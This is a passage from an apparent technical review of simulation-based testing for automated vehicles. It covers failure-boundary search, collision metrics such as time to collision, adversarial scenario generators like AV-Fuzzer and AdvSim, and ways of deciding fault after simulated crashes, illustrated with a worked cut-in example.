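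With only 90 evaluations on the two squares, the boundary rule alone was off by 94%, because it tended to refine one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone was off by 4.4%, but only 4% of its tests were failures. All three rules together were off by 3.6%, and 30% of their tests were failures. The combination is clearly better for a developer who wants both failures to study and a map of where they occur.

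The real application was runway detection for aircraft, not driving. A neural network had to find the runway in flight simulator images, and a missed runway counted as a failure. The search varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. It found 571 failures in 999 evaluations and estimated a failure probability of 0.58% under the assumed flight conditions. At that rate, random sampling from those conditions would have produced about six failures in as many evaluations. The true probability is unknown, so the case shows that the method finds failures efficiently but not how accurate the estimate is.

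### Why stepwise thresholds need a number

Some established methods for finding rare failures raise a threshold in steps. In the cut-in, such a method might run 1,000 random scenarios, keep the 100 with the closest approaches, generate new scenarios near those and again keep the closest tenth. Each step has a probability of about one in ten, so four steps can reach failures with a probability of one in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the overall failure probability.

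If each simulation returns only pass or fail, 1,000 passes are tied, so a method that keeps the tenth closest to failure has no way to rank them. The only available threshold is failure itself, the rare event the method is meant to approach gradually. Moss and colleagues rule out the multi-level cross-entropy method for this reason. A learned p̂ is continuous, but it can't provide intermediate thresholds until the search has found a failure, because a model trained only on passes has no information about where failures lie.

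### Boundaries learned on driving systems

*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) is an early driving example. The researchers trained a Gaussian process classifier on whether a simulated car collided as it approached the end of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the speeds of the two cars and the opening angle of the radar. Two sets of 100 simulations, sampled in different ways, gave boundaries between collision and no collision that were up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 1,000 simulations in each set, the largest difference fell to 1.25. The researchers chose all the scenarios in advance, so the classifier mapped the boundary but did not guide a search.

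Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, located boundaries for seven driving agents in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. In one test, two parked cars left a corridor that narrowed in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing, with three runs per width. They fitted a logistic curve to the verdicts,

P(clean pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(x − x*))),

where x is the width, β the steepness and x* the width at which half the runs pass without contact. For TFv6, a learned agent, x* was 2.84 m, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14 m. The verdicts of a rule-based expert separated cleanly, which leaves nothing to fit, so Bulat and colleagues reported the two neighbouring widths, 3.02 and 3.26 m. Thirty-six runs thus left an uncertainty of about half a metre for TFv6, even with a single parameter.

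The curve also assumes that the task gets steadily easier or harder as x increases. In another test, a vending machine and two bins were placed progressively further into the road. TFv6 often didn't drive past them even when nothing was in its lane, and it got past cleanly in every run only when they stood furthest into the road. A Gaussian process can represent that pattern if the tested positions are close enough together, but a logistic curve can't, and bisection could easily miss it.

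Other recent work learns from pass/fail results but still uses a continuous score to guide the search. In SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues chose scenarios with a genetic algorithm that used such a score as its fitness function, and trained a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a detailed one would give the same result. Scenarios where the two were likely to agree ran in the fast simulator. This method found 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as using the detailed simulator alone, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a conventional surrogate.

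Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, trained a small neural network on collision events to score the risk to the tested system at each moment. Collisions were too sparse to learn from quickly, so they gave each one extra weight and added a term based on the distance to the nearest adversary. *ScenePilot* therefore doesn't search using pass-or-fail results alone either. The driving studies show that models can learn useful information from these results, but the evidence that such a model can guide a search by itself comes from the artificial problems and the runway detector.

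### Rare failures, many parameters and noisy verdicts

In Moss and colleagues' artificial problems, failures were rare under the assumed operating conditions but not hard to find, since between 5% and 34% of tests spread at random over the whole parameter range failed. If the failure region took up only one ten-thousandth of the range, 999 random tests would have about a 10% chance of hitting it. The exploration rule spreads tests more evenly than random sampling does, but it uses no more information about where failures lie.

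More parameters make the boundary larger. It is a point with one parameter, a curve with two and a three-dimensional surface with four. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compares rules for finding such boundaries from yes-or-no answers, mainly for use in experiments on human perception. One rule, the straddle, combines closeness to the boundary with uncertainty, much like the second rule above. It was among the best with two parameters, but with eight it did worse than a fixed sequence of evenly spread tests.

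This happened because uncertainty is highest at the edges of the parameter range, and a space with many dimensions has many edges. On a six-parameter problem, one rule that used only the uncertainty at the candidate point placed 99% of its tests near an edge, compared with 47% for the evenly spread sequence. Rules that estimated how much a test would improve the whole map did best. Moss and colleagues' mixture of rules might avoid some of this problem, but they tested it on at most two parameters. Letham and colleagues recommend always including an evenly spread baseline, which seems even more important for a driving search with ten parameters.

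The boundary rule concentrates its tests where results are noisiest. If a scenario fails half the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times in the CARLA driving simulator with the same random seed, they got two different outcomes because the physics diverged after a collision. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning that their results could change between identical runs.

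A single wrong verdict can ruin a bisection. If the cut-in at 20 m fails by chance, the search moves to gaps between 20 and 30 m and never returns to the boundary at 17.3 m. A model fitted to all the verdicts can recover if it allows for noise and the search runs more tests nearby. For noisy systems, Moss and colleagues drew tests at random in proportion to each rule's score instead of always choosing the highest-scoring test. On an artificial navigation task with one parameter and a failure probability of about 0.04%, roughly 9% of their tests found failures. Discarding flaky scenarios is simpler, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports doing so for 1% to 5% of its tests. In a boundary search, however, the discarded scenarios may be the ones closest to the boundary.

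## What do searches find when distance or time to collision steers them?

Most searches for driving failures can compute a score from the distances and speeds in the trace, so they do not have to learn one from verdicts. Searches that minimise distance or time to collision (TTC) usually find collisions much faster than random sampling. But they tend to find the same few kinds of collision repeatedly, and in many of these collisions the adversary cuts in too close for any driver to stop.

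Traffic researchers devised these metrics before automated driving, to study near misses between human drivers. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits time to collision (TTC) to a 1972 paper by Hayward and calls it the most used metric of criticality, or how dangerous a situation is. TTC remains a common search objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it to train an adversary. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), language models propose the scenarios, and the search aims for a higher collision rate and a lower TTC.

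### The metrics and their blind spots

In this table, d is the distance to another road user, c is the closing speed, v is the ego vehicle's speed and a is its hardest braking.

| Metric | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | smallest d during the run | speed |
| TTC | d/c | danger when the gap is not closing |
| Required deceleration | c²/(2d) | reaction time, steering |
| Stopping-distance margin | free distance ahead − v²/(2a) | the other car's motion, if the free distance is simply the current gap |
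| Impact speed | c at the moment of contact | near misses |
| Weighted composite | w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … | which of the metrics produced the score |

A car that follows another at 1 m and the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it would hit the leader almost at once if the leader braked. TTC can also be infinite when paths cross. If the ego vehicle will reach a crossing point in 2 s and another car will reach it half a second later, a program that treats the cars as points moving at constant speed predicts no collision. In *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of 43 metrics, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) therefore consider TTC suitable for car-following but weak at intersections. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one car leaving a shared area and the other entering it, works better there.

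The next table gives the metrics for the cut-in at the moment the other car enters the lane, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and the other car at 12 m/s.

| Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | Stopping-distance margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 6.7 m | no contact |
| 20 m | 2.5 s | 1.6 m/s² | −13.3 m | no contact |
| 16 m | 2 s | 2 m/s² | −17.3 m | impact at 4 m/s |
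| 3 m | 0.38 s | 10.7 m/s² | −30.3 m | impact at 8 m/s |

At a gap of 16 m, braking at 2 m/s² would be enough if it began at once. The tested system can brake at 6 m/s² but still crashes, because by the time it reacts the gap is 4 m and the required deceleration has risen to 8 m/s². The stopping-distance margin, by contrast, overstates the danger. It is negative at 20 m, where the cars never touch, because it is calculated as if the other car were stationary.

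Impact speed gives no information about the first two rows, but it can rank crashes by harm. Westhofen and colleagues estimate the probability of a fatality as (Δv/31.74)⁴, where Δv is the change in a car's speed in m/s. For two cars of equal mass, Δv is half the closing speed. The estimate is 0.0016% for the 16 m cut-in and 0.025% for the 3 m one. Both risks are tiny, but a search that maximises this estimate would score the 3 m crash 16 times as high.

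### How to judge a metric

Westhofen and colleagues call a metric valid if it tracks the actual probability and severity of accidents, and reliable if a slight change in danger changes it only slightly. Time to collision (TTC) can be unreliable because a one-degree change in a car's heading can remove the predicted collision, which makes the value jump to infinity. TTC then stays at infinity for every scenario without a predicted collision, so a search can't use it to tell which of those scenarios is closer to one.

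Two further criteria depend on a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous scenarios that the metric flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. If the cut-in gaps are spread evenly between 1 and 60 m, a TTC threshold of 2 s flags every gap below 16 m, which includes 92% of the crashes and produces no false alarms. A threshold of 3 s flags all the crashes but also 16% of the scenarios that end without contact.

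The review also gives the example of a developer who needs a metric to find critical versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic. It rejects TTC because the motion model often predicts no collision, the distance of closest encounter because it leaves out speed, and Δv because it applies only to crashes. The remaining metrics include post-encroachment time and required acceleration. Most of these ratings are expert judgement, since the reviewers found no published evidence for many metrics.

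### AV-Fuzzer, AdvSim and PAFOT

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the stopping-distance margin to steer a genetic algorithm that varied when the other cars sped up, slowed down or changed lanes. It tested version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a freeway and an urban road. Each scenario's score was its smallest margin. When a scenario scored especially low, a local search tried variations of it at twice the usual mutation rate. When scores stopped improving, the program generated 1,000 random candidates and restarted from those whose trajectories differed most from everything it had tried.

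In 20 hours, or roughly 330 simulations, AV-Fuzzer found 13 safety violations. Adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning found five in the same time, and random testing found one. The researchers sorted the 13 violations into five types. In one type, a car overtook the ego vehicle, cut in and slowed down, and Apollo did not predict the manoeuvre. Another 180 hours produced 46 more violations but no new type.

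*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changed the path of one nearby vehicle in recorded traffic and recomputed what the ego vehicle's laser scanner would have detected, so the search could test perception as well as planning. Its main objective added a collision term to a measure of how far the system's plan departed from what the human driver did. The search used Bayesian optimisation, with 75 attempts per scenario. The collision rate of P3, a neural driving system, rose from 8.5% in the original scenarios to 32.0% in the altered ones. For three other systems, it rose from 20.4% to 25.2%, from 14.5% to 42.2% and from 12.1% to 31.6%.

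When the researchers instead minimised the closest distance to the ego vehicle, P3 collided in only 13.5% of scenarios, possibly because an adversary can get very close by driving alongside the ego vehicle without disturbing its plan. Giamattei and colleagues found a similar result on their left-turn route, where the adversary learned to approach the ego vehicle but seldom collided with it.

AdvSim's collision rates probably overstate the danger, because each system made one five-second driving plan and could not revise it. Even so, after Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on scenarios of this kind, its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% in the adversarial scenarios and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original ones.

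*PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to minimise a weighted sum of four metrics: the lowest TTC, the smallest distance, a "safety distance" and the time until a collision. Two adversaries moved between eight positions around the ego vehicle, so the search spent little time bringing them close. Each method ran ten times in the CARLA simulator.

| Method | Scenarios | Collisions | Share | Average time until collision |
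|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAFOT | 4,945 | 3,981 | 81% | 20.7 s |
| AV-Fuzzer | 4,327 | 2,438 | 56% | 34.3 s |
| Random | 4,000 | 997 | 25% | 37.6 s |

PAFOT clearly produced the most collisions, but the comparison doesn't show that its objective was the reason, because it also moved the adversaries differently. The tested system was CARLA's built-in traffic controller, which crashed in a quarter of the random scenarios. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues did not report how many different kinds of collision they found.

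The composite itself is questionable. It adds seconds to metres, so its weights have to serve as exchange rates between them. The safety distance is

(v₁ − v₂)t + ½(a₁ − a₂)t², with t = 3 s,

where v₁ and v₂ are the two cars' speeds and a₁ and a₂ their accelerations. If car 1 is the ego vehicle, as in the paper's TTC formula, minimising this term favours adversaries that are faster than the ego vehicle. In the cut-in, it equals 24 m at every gap, and it would fall if the other car sped up and made the situation safer. For an adversary behind the ego vehicle, it rewards driving into the back of it.

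### Searching for conflicts first

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that closeness to a collision is too narrow a guide. A genetic algorithm keeps the closest scenarios as parents, so after a few generations most of its scenarios descend from a handful of similar near misses. It discards a scenario in which another car crosses the ego vehicle's path ten seconds too late to hit it, even though the two could collide if that car were faster. The researchers plotted 100 consecutive AV-Fuzzer simulations and found that most of the collisions were of one type.

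Their method first looks for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 s of each other. The score in this stage is the number of conflicts in the scenario. If two paths cross but the vehicles arrive 3 to 15 s apart, the algorithm speeds up or slows down the adversary by 1 m/s from the start of the run to narrow that gap.

After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to a second stage, which tries to turn them into collisions. The score there is

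F = average of (3 − Δt) + (3 − smallest Δt),

where Δt is the time between the two arrivals in each conflict. One conflict with a Δt of 1 s scores 2 + 2 = 4. The algorithm changes the adversary's speed just before the conflict, for instance by making a car ahead of the ego vehicle brake.

In the cut-in, the ego vehicle reaches the other car's position within 3 s at any gap up to 60 m. Each of these gaps counts as one conflict, so the first stage scores a 3 m gap the same as a 40 m gap. The second stage rewards shorter gaps, but it can also reward fewer conflicts. Adding a conflict with a Δt of 2 s to the example above lowers the score from 4 to 3.5.

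Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two adversaries. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 simulations per run. MOSAT, another genetic algorithm, combines single manoeuvres into larger patterns.

| Method | Collisions per run | Types of collision | Simulations to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
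| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | not reported |
| Second stage only, random changes | 123 | 4 | not reported |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage search found twice as many types, which is a good reason not to judge a search by its collision count alone. The last two rows suggest that the conflict stage accounts for only part of the improvement. Targeted changes raised the number of types from four to seven, and adding the conflict stage raised it to eleven. MOSAT reached nine with a score based on closeness, so large and varied changes can offset much of the narrowness that Chen and colleagues describe. They defined the types themselves, and their method's total varied between nine and twelve between runs.

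AV-Fuzzer's results show how much collision counts depend on the set-up. It found failures in about 4% of simulations with Apollo 3.5, 19% with Apollo 7.0 and 56% with CARLA's traffic controller. The roads, traffic and rules for counting a failure also differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the three systems.

### Why the gap keeps shrinking

In the cut-in, the TTC when the other car enters the lane is g/8 seconds, where g is the gap in metres, so a search that minimises TTC ends at the smallest gap the developer allows. If that gap is 2 m, the TTC is 0.25 s. The car behind could not avoid contact, because even with an instant reaction it would have to brake at 16 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres.

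TTC nevertheless predicts crashes very well in this example. A threshold of 2.17 s, which corresponds to 17.3 m, separates every crash from every pass. But a search steered by TTC moves toward the lowest values, away from the crashes just below 17.3 m that are most informative for a developer.

Other versions of the objective weaken or strengthen this pull. The lowest TTC over a run is zero in every crash, so gaps of 16 m and 2 m score the same. If the search picked evenly among gaps of 2 m or more that end in a crash, 22% of its picks would be below 5.3 m, where even instant braking at 6 m/s² can't prevent the collision. Adding impact speed to the objective favours gaps below 12 m, where impact speed is highest. A reward for quick collisions, like the one in PAFOT, leads the search back to 2 m, where the crash happens soonest.

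Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report very short cut-ins in *AuthSim*. They trained adversaries by reinforcement learning in a simple highway simulator, changing only the reward, and generated 1,000 scenarios with each reward. In the collisions that followed a lane change, they measured the gap when the adversary touched the lane marking and the time from then until impact.

| Reward based on | All collisions | Average gap | Average time to impact |
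|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 290 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Time to brake | 256 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Required deceleration | 290 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim's safety regions | 287 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

Time to brake is the time left before braking can no longer prevent the collision. The choice of metric had little effect on the number of collisions but clearly changed the gaps. With the time-to-collision reward, a car that braked instantly at 4 m/s², the maximum assumed in the experiment, could have slowed by only about 2 m/s before impact.

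A system that passes such extreme tests may still fail milder ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined eight open-source driving systems and found that, for most of them, success did not reliably carry over from harder tests to easier ones. Some passed a harder test and failed an easier one. They also cite a manual review in which other road users were judged to be at fault in about four in five of the accidents AV-Fuzzer generated.

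### What realism constraints repair

A limit on the adversary's acceleration rules out impossible movements. AdvSim allowed at most 2 m/s² of forward acceleration or braking and 3 m/s² sideways. Moving 3.5 m sideways, about one lane, then takes at least 2.2 s, so the adversary can't jump into the ego vehicle's path. A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, makes its movements smoother. But neither limit sets a minimum gap. A car that starts its lane change 19 m ahead of the ego vehicle and travels 8 m/s slower will be only 2 m ahead when it finishes, without any abrupt movement.

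AdvSim therefore added a second constraint, that the adversary's path must not collide with the path the human driver took in the recording, so the ego vehicle always has at least one way through. This removes many scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable, but it requires a recording for every scenario, and the human's path may be out of reach once the tested system has driven differently for a few seconds.

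The developer can also use the ego vehicle's braking ability to decide which gaps to reward. AuthSim divides the road ahead into regions. In the cut-in, its danger region would end at 5.3 m, the distance the ego vehicle needs if it brakes instantly. Its boundary region also allows for the reaction time and would end at 17.3 m if the ego vehicle holds its speed while reacting. The reward gives the boundary region the most weight. This lengthened the average gap by more than half compared with the TTC reward, to 0.75 s, which is still only half the reaction time in the cut-in example. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) applies a stricter rule and generates the most critical scenarios that the ego vehicle could still handle safely, given its measured braking and acceleration. Both approaches require the developer to assume what counts as avoidable.

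Penalising unlikely behaviour sounds simpler, but the form of the penalty matters. Suppose, as before, that ordinary cut-in gaps average 40 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and that the search minimises

g/8 + λ(40 − g)/10,

which is the TTC plus a weight λ times the number of standard deviations below the average. Both terms are straight lines in g. If λ is below 1.25, the search still goes to the smallest gap, and if λ is above 1.25, it stays at 40 m. No weight makes it settle near 17 m.

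Squaring the number of standard deviations fixes this. The best gap is then 40 − 6.25/λ, which is 16 m at λ = 0.26 but 8.8 m at λ = 0.20 and 22 m at λ = 0.35. To choose the right weight, the developer would have to know roughly where crashes begin. The adaptive stress testing reward avoids this because it is highest for the most likely crash, which in the cut-in has a gap just below 17.3 m. It still depends on a sound model of what ordinary drivers do, and a likely crash can be the other driver's fault.

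A search that draws its adversaries from a model of real traffic favours likely behaviour. This removes odd behaviour that simple limits don't rule out, such as a car repeatedly changing lanes for no reason. But ordinary traffic rarely produces crashes, so the search has to make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, which can bring back unavoidable crashes. Yang and colleagues also tested NADE, which models traffic on recorded driving and raises the probability of attacks on the ego vehicle. Its cut-ins averaged 5.73 m and 0.53 s before impact, little better than those of the TTC reward. Short cut-ins do occur on real roads, so even a perfect traffic model would produce some crashes that nobody could avoid.

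Rewarding diversity deals with repetition. AV-Fuzzer's restarts, for example, compare each new candidate's trajectories with all earlier ones. *Teach-to-Crash* uses a weaker method, telling its language models to avoid near-duplicates without enforcing this in the program, and it measures diversity numerically only after the search. Crashes with very different trajectories can still have the same cause in the software, as AV-Fuzzer's 46 additional violations of known types suggest. Diversity also doesn't make a scenario fair. A car cutting in 2 m ahead from the left and one cutting in from the right are different scenarios, but the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision in either.

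## How is fault decided after a simulated collision?

A program can decide fault by checking how the two cars touched or whether one of them broke a rule of conduct, or by rerunning the scenario with a different driver controlling the ego vehicle. These methods often assign fault differently for the same crash because each tests for something else.

### Three meanings of fault

Calling the tested system at fault can mean that it broke a rule, that a competent driver would have avoided the crash, or that some manoeuvre would have avoided it.

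The cut-in separates the last two meanings. The ego vehicle closes on the other car at 8 m/s and, with its reaction time of 1.5 s, crashes at any gap below 17.3 m. A driver who reacts in 0.75 s and brakes just as hard, at 6 m/s², needs only

8 × 0.75 + 8²/(2 × 6) = 11.3 m.

At a gap of 16 m, this driver avoids the crash. At 8 m, the driver crashes but could have avoided it by braking the moment the other car entered the lane. At 3 m, even braking at that moment would not prevent the crash.

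Whether anyone broke a rule is separate from whether the collision could have been avoided. The driver who cuts in at 16 m may have broken a rule, but the developer still needs to know that the tested system reacted too slowly. A tested system that runs a red light has broken a rule even if no driver could have avoided the car coming from the side once in the junction.

An attributable failure is a collision for which the tested system is at fault under a stated standard. If the standard is the driver with the 0.75 s reaction time, collisions at gaps from 11.3 to 17.3 m are attributable failures. They make up 37% of all collisions when every gap from 1 to 60 m is equally likely.

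### Contact geometry

The simplest method uses only the moment of contact to decide fault. nuPlan, a driving-software benchmark built on recorded traffic, sorts collisions this way. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) gives the thresholds for a version used in its own benchmark.

| Situation at contact | Threshold | Ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle stationary | below 0.1 m/s | no |
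| Other vehicle stationary | below 0.1 m/s | yes |
| Other vehicle ahead | within a 60° cone in front, gap closing faster than 0.5 m/s | yes |
| Other vehicle behind | within a 30° sector at the rear | only if changing lanes |
| Contact from the side | all remaining cases | only if changing lanes |

The program infers a lane change if the ego vehicle overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 m sideways relative to its heading. Requiring both conditions prevents false detections on bends and narrow roads. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as the ego vehicle's fault.

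Deciding fault from the contact alone doesn't require rerunning the simulation, so it can label thousands of traces with very little compute. But it ignores everything that happened before the contact. If an adversary cuts in and the ego vehicle hits it from behind, the ego vehicle is labeled at fault whether the gap was 16 m or 3 m. If the adversary is still moving across when the two touch side to side, the ego vehicle is labeled not at fault because it stayed in its lane. A cut-in at 3 m can therefore produce either label, depending on how far across the adversary is at contact.

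The same limitation can excuse bad driving. If the tested system stops for no reason on a motorway and the next car hits it, the system doesn't count as at fault because it was stationary. If it runs a red light, it counts as at fault when its front hits a crossing car, but not when the crossing car hits its side.

In the benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues, the at-fault label has little effect on the score. An at-fault collision sets a scenario's score to zero, but every collision ends the run, and a run that ends before the vehicle reaches the goal also scores zero.

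### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), fault depends on how the vehicles drove before the collision. Researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye introduced RSS, and Hasuo (2022) explains its logic in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Each RSS rule pairs a condition with a *proper response*. A program can check the condition from the current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the vehicle starts it while the condition still holds.

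For one car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car may take up to ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b, a comfortable rate, while the front car may brake at B, an emergency rate. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's shortest stopping distance. The proper response is to start braking at b within ρ seconds.

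The proof covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and the front car brakes as hard as it can. Because B is larger than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. If the gap is positive at both moments, the cars never touch.

Hasuo cites example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². For the speeds in the cut-in, the safe distance is then

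20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² + 20.6²/8 − 12²/16 = 50.1 m.

Every cut-in that ends in a crash therefore begins well inside the safe distance. RSS adds five informal principles for deciding fault. The two relevant here are that drivers must not cut in recklessly and that a driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so.

If "recklessly" means inside the safe distance, the other driver broke a principle in every one of these crashes. The tested system may have broken one too. A car that held its speed for 0.3 s and then braked at 4 m/s² would have needed 8 × 0.3 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 10.4 m to avoid contact. If it had accelerated while responding, as the worst case allows, it would have needed 11.7 m. So at gaps between about 11 and 17.3 m, both drivers did something wrong. A developer who wants to improve the tested system should count these crashes, even if an insurer might blame the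 other driver.

The result depends on the parameter values the developer chooses. Raising the response time ρ from 0.3 s to 1 s increases the safe distance from 50.1 m to 72.5 m, so more cut-ins count as reckless. The principles also need a separate mathematical definition for each type of scenario. The guarantee against collisions assumes that other road users behave responsibly. Hasuo gives the example of a car that cannot avoid a collision because the cars surrounding it all close in.

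### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Rerunning the scenario tests more directly whether the collision was avoidable. UN Regulation 157, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on motorways. It contains two driver models for separating preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. The models apply to cut-ins, to "cut-outs" in which a car changes lanes and reveals a slower one ahead, and to sudden braking by the car in front.

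The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the scenario that ended in a crash and keep the other car on the same path at the same speeds.
2. Remove the tested system's reaction, so that the ego vehicle holds its speed.
3. Let the driver model brake when its own rules tell it to.
4. Call the crash preventable if the model avoids contact, and unpreventable if it doesn't.

One of the two models, the fuzzy safety model, reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at up to 4 m/s² for comfort and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. "Fuzzy" means that its measures of danger can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of switching between safe and unsafe.

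The model first checks whether the other car is moving toward the ego vehicle's path and could get there before the ego vehicle has passed it. The condition is

sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + lengths of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s.

For a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 8 m/s and cars 4.5 m long, the right-hand side is 3.7 s. A car 1.7 m to the side meets the condition if it drifts over at 0.5 m/s, but not at 0.4 m/s.

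If the condition holds, the model determines how hard to brake. For an ego vehicle at constant speed, the emergency measure compares the gap with the distances needed when braking at 6 m/s² and at 4 m/s², both after a 0.75 s reaction. In the cut-in, these distances are 11.3 m and 14 m. The model brakes at 6 m/s² when the gap is 11.3 m or less, and the braking eases toward 4 m/s² as the gap widens to 14 m. A separate, more cautious measure, which accounts for the possibility that the other car will brake to a stop, requires braking at 4 m/s² even when the gap is 40 m, where the tested system has no difficulty.

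The 11.3 m figure is calculated as if the brakes reach full force at once. The regulation limits the rate at which deceleration increases to 12.65 m/s³, so reaching 6 m/s² takes about half a second. With that limit, a driver who reacts in 0.75 s would need 13.2 m, which would shrink the band of attributable failures by almost a third.

In the other model, the competent and careful driver model, the simulated driver watches only how far the other car has moved within its own lane. Once that car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of the lane, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to start braking. The driver brakes only if the TTC is under 2 s, and deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 s.

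If this driver started reacting when the other car entered the lane, it would need 15.7 m in the cut-in, and only crashes between 15.7 and 17.3 m would be attributable. It actually starts reacting earlier, while the other car is still in its own lane. A head start of half a second would lower the boundary by 4 m, to 11.7 m. The faster the other car moves sideways, the smaller the head start is.

### Rewinding to look for an escape

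A reference driver shows what one particular driver would have done. A program can test whether any driver could have avoided the crash by rewinding the simulation to shortly before it and trying many alternative maneuvers.

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues rewound each crash by 2 s, based on research on human reaction times. They then tried up to 100 other settings of the tested planner's three parameters, which controlled its braking and the width of the area it watched. If none avoided the crash, they handed the ego vehicle to a learned policy. At each step, this policy sampled 30 actions and took the one with the lowest estimated chance of a collision. If the learned policy crashed too, they called the crash unavoidable.

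The experiment tested a simple rule-based planner at an intersection, with 15,000 simulations for each row of the table. The other cars used either 50 similar driving policies or 50 varied ones.

| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the learned policy | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
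| Oncoming car turns across | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The procedure found a way to avoid 377 of the 511 crashes, or 74%. Where new settings alone were enough, they also suggested how to repair the planner. In one crash, the planner braked for a car that had stopped ahead in a bend, but the car then fell outside the narrow area the planner was monitoring, and the planner accelerated and hit it. Widening that area should have prevented the crash, though it could also change the planner's behaviour elsewhere. In some of the unavoidable crashes, another car left its course and drove straight at the ego vehicle.

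The 74% figure is weak evidence about what would happen at road speeds. The ego vehicle could drive at no more than 2 m/s and brake at no more than 1 m/s², so 2 s was exactly enough to stop from top speed.

A fixed rewind also allows responses that depend on hindsight. In the 3 m cut-in, the cars collide 0.375 s after the other car enters the lane. Two seconds before impact, that car is still in the next lane and 16 m ahead. The ego vehicle could easily avoid the collision by braking then, but it has no reason to. A search that tries many settings and calls a crash avoidable if any of them prevents it will therefore classify every crash in the cut-in as avoidable. The search can avoid this error by starting no earlier than the other car's first visible move and adding a reaction time before the ego vehicle may respond.

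The problem is greater when the escape may begin at the start of the scenario. *A2CoST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) deliberately left liability aside and required only that a collision be avoidable. It first used a logic program to plan manoeuvres for all the cars that left the ego vehicle a clear route. It then put the tested system in charge of the ego vehicle and varied the other cars' manoeuvres until there was a crash. Finally, it held the other cars' behaviour fixed and randomly varied the details of the ego vehicle's planned route until the ego vehicle avoided a collision. This proves that a safe route existed, but not that a driver could have known to take it.

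A crash may be avoidable even if a search finds no way to escape it. Nishiyama and colleagues labelled 134 crashes unavoidable because 100 settings and one learned policy all failed to prevent them, but a better driver might have survived some of them. A formula can settle whether a crash was avoidable in a simple braking problem like the cut-in, but usually not at a junction with several moving cars.

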